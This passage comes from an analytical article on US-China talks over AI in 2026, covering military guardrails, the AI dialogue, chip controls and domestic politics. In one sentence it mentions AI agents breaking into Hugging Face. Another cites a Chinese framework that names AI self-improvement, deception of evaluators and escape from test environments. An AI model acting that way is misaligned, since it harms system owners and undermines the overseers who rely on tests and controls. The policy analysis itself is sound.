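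Bessent may have done the same with the military agreement. His report is plausible, because China's account of the Shenzhen meeting says that AI should stay under human control. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether the agreement would require a commander to confirm every strike or only to approve the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

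An earlier promise is better documented. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. The 2026 agreement would cover far more decisions, and both armed forces have reasons to interpret it loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. The Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, less than a week after Xi's visit.

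### Has the dialogue met?

Whether the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September or November depends partly on what counts as a meeting. China's commerce ministry said that the September trade talks had included the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This would explain why both written texts refer to the "next" exchange. But Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that the US administration considered the November talks the first.

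The two governments promised an exchange, in November according to the Chinese text and by November according to the American one. On 17 November the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). News reports on Shenzhen describe the two presidents discussing AI but don't mention a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the governments kept even this modest promise on time.

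The trade talks moved faster. The Board of Trade, which the two governments set up to handle tariffs on selected goods, first met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Tariffs are easier to negotiate because officials have handled them for decades and each side knows what it wants.

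The incident channel also has no publicly named staff and no published procedure for what happens after an alert. Experts expect different thresholds for using it. Paul Triolo thinks a break-in by an AI agent could be enough, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the governments would probably concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. A break-in at a Chinese company like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face would require a warning under Triolo's threshold but might not under Chan's.

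### How costly does racing look?

Trump's language suggests that he now sees racing as more dangerous. In September he called warnings of an AI catastrophe a "hoax", but two months later he worried aloud that the technology might be too powerful.

The timing makes it hard to tell how firm this change is. According to KJZZ, Trump announced the guardrails while under pressure over a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Voters in both parties had also just shown that they opposed unlimited data centre growth. If his concern came mainly from these pressures, it could fade as quickly as the alarm did in the earlier example of false readiness.

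His condition about trillions of dollars leaves room for testing rules and incident reports, but probably not for a long halt. If advanced AI is worth the $17 trillion or more a year that Abraham and colleagues cite, delaying it by a few months would exceed his limit.

Bessent sees plenty of danger in AI, but attributes it to China. He told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. In RAND's model, this belief increases the value of coming first but not the downside of racing. A government that is very worried about AI can therefore become less willing to slow down.

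Public fear is a poor guide to what leaders believe, although Roussel and colleagues rely partly on a poll that measured it. A worried public can make a president want to be seen acting, so he might hold a press conference about guardrails without changing his own view of the danger. Public fear matters more if it changes which politicians hold power. It is even weaker evidence of what leaders believe in China, where they don't face competitive national elections.

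Chinese official documents describe the technical danger more specifically than Trump does. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names self-improvement, deception of evaluators and escape from test environments, which are close to what Western safety researchers fear. The framework suggests that at least some Chinese officials now take runaway AI more seriously than China's delegation in Geneva seemed to in 2024.

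But a government can recognise a danger without believing that racing makes it worse. The framework is not binding and doesn't show that Xi would give up any progress. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the dialogue was meant to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This wording fits harm by criminals or hostile users better than loss of control. A government that worried mainly about misuse could tighten domestic rules and keep developing at full speed.

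### Who expects to win?

Trump put the American lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips. These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The American lead is very large in computing power, but Scher and colleagues estimate that it is only six months in models.

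A large lead can make a frightened leader willing to pause, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, but Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the American lead. He believes that the United States can win and that "whoever wins SI wins".

Trump takes a different view of nuclear weapons than of AI. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin reaffirmed in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That statement expresses the belief that neither side can win, which is half of a mutually hurting stalemate. Trump made his remark about winning in AI the following day. The September texts contain no comparable statement about AI.

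China's leaders do not publicly predict victory in the same way, so their beliefs are harder to judge. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and its behaviour is consistent with this. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to develop their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that had given up on the race would have less reason to seek independence from American chips. But Bessent has an interest in presenting American controls as successful, and low orders could have other causes.

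### Is there a way out?

Both governments say they want to manage the risks of AI together, a position they could not state jointly before May. Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for governing AI worldwide. Each side therefore seems to believe that the other will talk about safety.

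The United States and China disagree about what a fair settlement would look like. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington appears to want joint management of the risks while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's statements support that reading, since he says the military understanding has nothing to do with competition. To Beijing, American chip controls combined with a joint limit on AI could look like a way to keep China permanently behind.

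China's attitude to nuclear talks shows how it might respond to proposed limits on AI. According to the American list of results, Trump advocated arms control negotiations among the United States, Russia and China, but the Chinese list omits this. Global Times reported the view that such talks would be neither fair nor realistic, because China's arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. If Chinese leaders reason about AI in the same way, they will want to catch up before they accept equal limits, much as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

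The new chip rules make this harder. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed them, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued that Beijing's priority was to stop further American controls. If so, China may value the AI dialogue partly because it protects its relationship with Trump, whatever the talks achieve on safety.

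Other institutions are unlikely to solve the problem soon. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, while Trump opposes any "globalist" rules. The Security Council could not enforce a limit on either country, because both have a veto. The UN could still help with less contentious work, such as agreeing on definitions or collecting incident reports. It might also bring other countries into an agreement after the United States and China had made one.

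States in the supply chain have leverage, but several have aligned themselves with Washington. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and building trusted supply chains. China would have reason to doubt these partners' neutrality as mediators. That doesn't rule them out, since Chester Crocker mediated in southern Africa even though the US government had its own interests there. Singapore or the United Kingdom could host technical talks, for example, but neither is likely to threaten to withhold technology from Washington.

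### Can each government deliver its own side?

The US government has more power over developers than its laws suggest. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A president can therefore take a product off the market quickly without a new law. Stopping a training run could be harder, and neither the June order nor the voluntary White House Accord requires it.

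Trump also said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforced this, it would keep more of the world's AI chips within reach of American inspectors, though he did not present it as a safety measure.

Trump's officials disagree about China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling it American chips, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish. Bessent plays down the difference, but a dispute over what to sell would make it harder to negotiate any deal in which China gets chips in return for restraint.

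Congress is another obstacle. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Democrats who won both houses in November are divided on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Other Democrats used the September summit to warn Trump against loosening chip controls. Offering China chips in return for a commitment to slow down might please Democrats like Ansari but anger those who want to keep the controls. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on military AI in June, one of them about human responsibility for weapons, and neither has passed.

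China's government has fewer domestic obstacles to a treaty. Its regulators can already inspect training data, and Xi doesn't need an opposition party's votes to approve a treaty. But he would have difficulty proving that he had carried it out. Dodge and Hochberg warn that the Communist Party could exempt Chinese companies from a treaty. This is speculative, but Washington would need inspections to rule it out.

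Both governments have also made economic officials partly responsible for the AI talks. The New York talks were trade consultations, and Bessent has become the main American voice on the dialogue. These officials are in frequent contact and have their presidents' trust, but they are not specialists in model evaluation, and they must also bargain over tariffs, farm goods and minerals. If the trade truce is not extended when it expires on 10 January, the AI talks could stop too.

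The relationship between the presidents may not last either. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would get along while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times. Trump has two years left in office, and an agreement that depends on him personally might not outlast his term.

### Near the limit, or only a beginning?

McGuire thinks the September results may already be about as much as the relationship can support. The United States is ahead, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept restraint. In ripeness terms, neither sees a stalemate. He still thinks the dialogue is worthwhile because it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

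Others expect more from the talks. After the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) published a commentary that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said the meeting had given the subject a more practical framework. After Shenzhen, Wu Xinbo, a Fudan scholar, told Global Times that Trump's losses in the midterm elections had not changed his basic approach to China. Wu wanted working teams to put the leaders' understandings into practice. Analysts quoted by CBS News also saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

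November's events give these optimists some support. Trump went from refusing to add guardrails to announcing them, and Bessent described a more useful agenda than the one in the September texts. But so far the change is only in what American officials say. McGuire was judging results, and Shenzhen added no written obligations to those of September. His explanation also fits the November chip rules, which Washington introduced just before a friendly summit.

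There are few signs that the United States or China is ready to do more than talk. Neither government is known to have stopped a valuable training run or moved chips to monitored sites to reassure the other, and neither has accepted inspection. Exchanging testing methods would be useful, but it would not let Chinese officials examine an American model, and Trump has said he is "not looking to open it up".

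The condition of support from a hardliner is partly met. Bessent is one of the administration's China hawks, and his endorsement makes it harder for other hawks to call the dialogue a concession. But he defends it by saying it will not affect the AI race. His support would mean more if he defended a rule that slowed American laboratories.

The clearest positive sign is that the two governments have kept AI on their agenda since May, even after the first alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model passed and during a dispute over chips. They may take it up again in Miami, where Trump expects Xi at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A written text on the guardrails, or named staff for the incident channel, would go further than anything agreed in Shenzhen. Without either, the two governments will have shown that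 they want to keep discussing AI, but not that they want to limit it.
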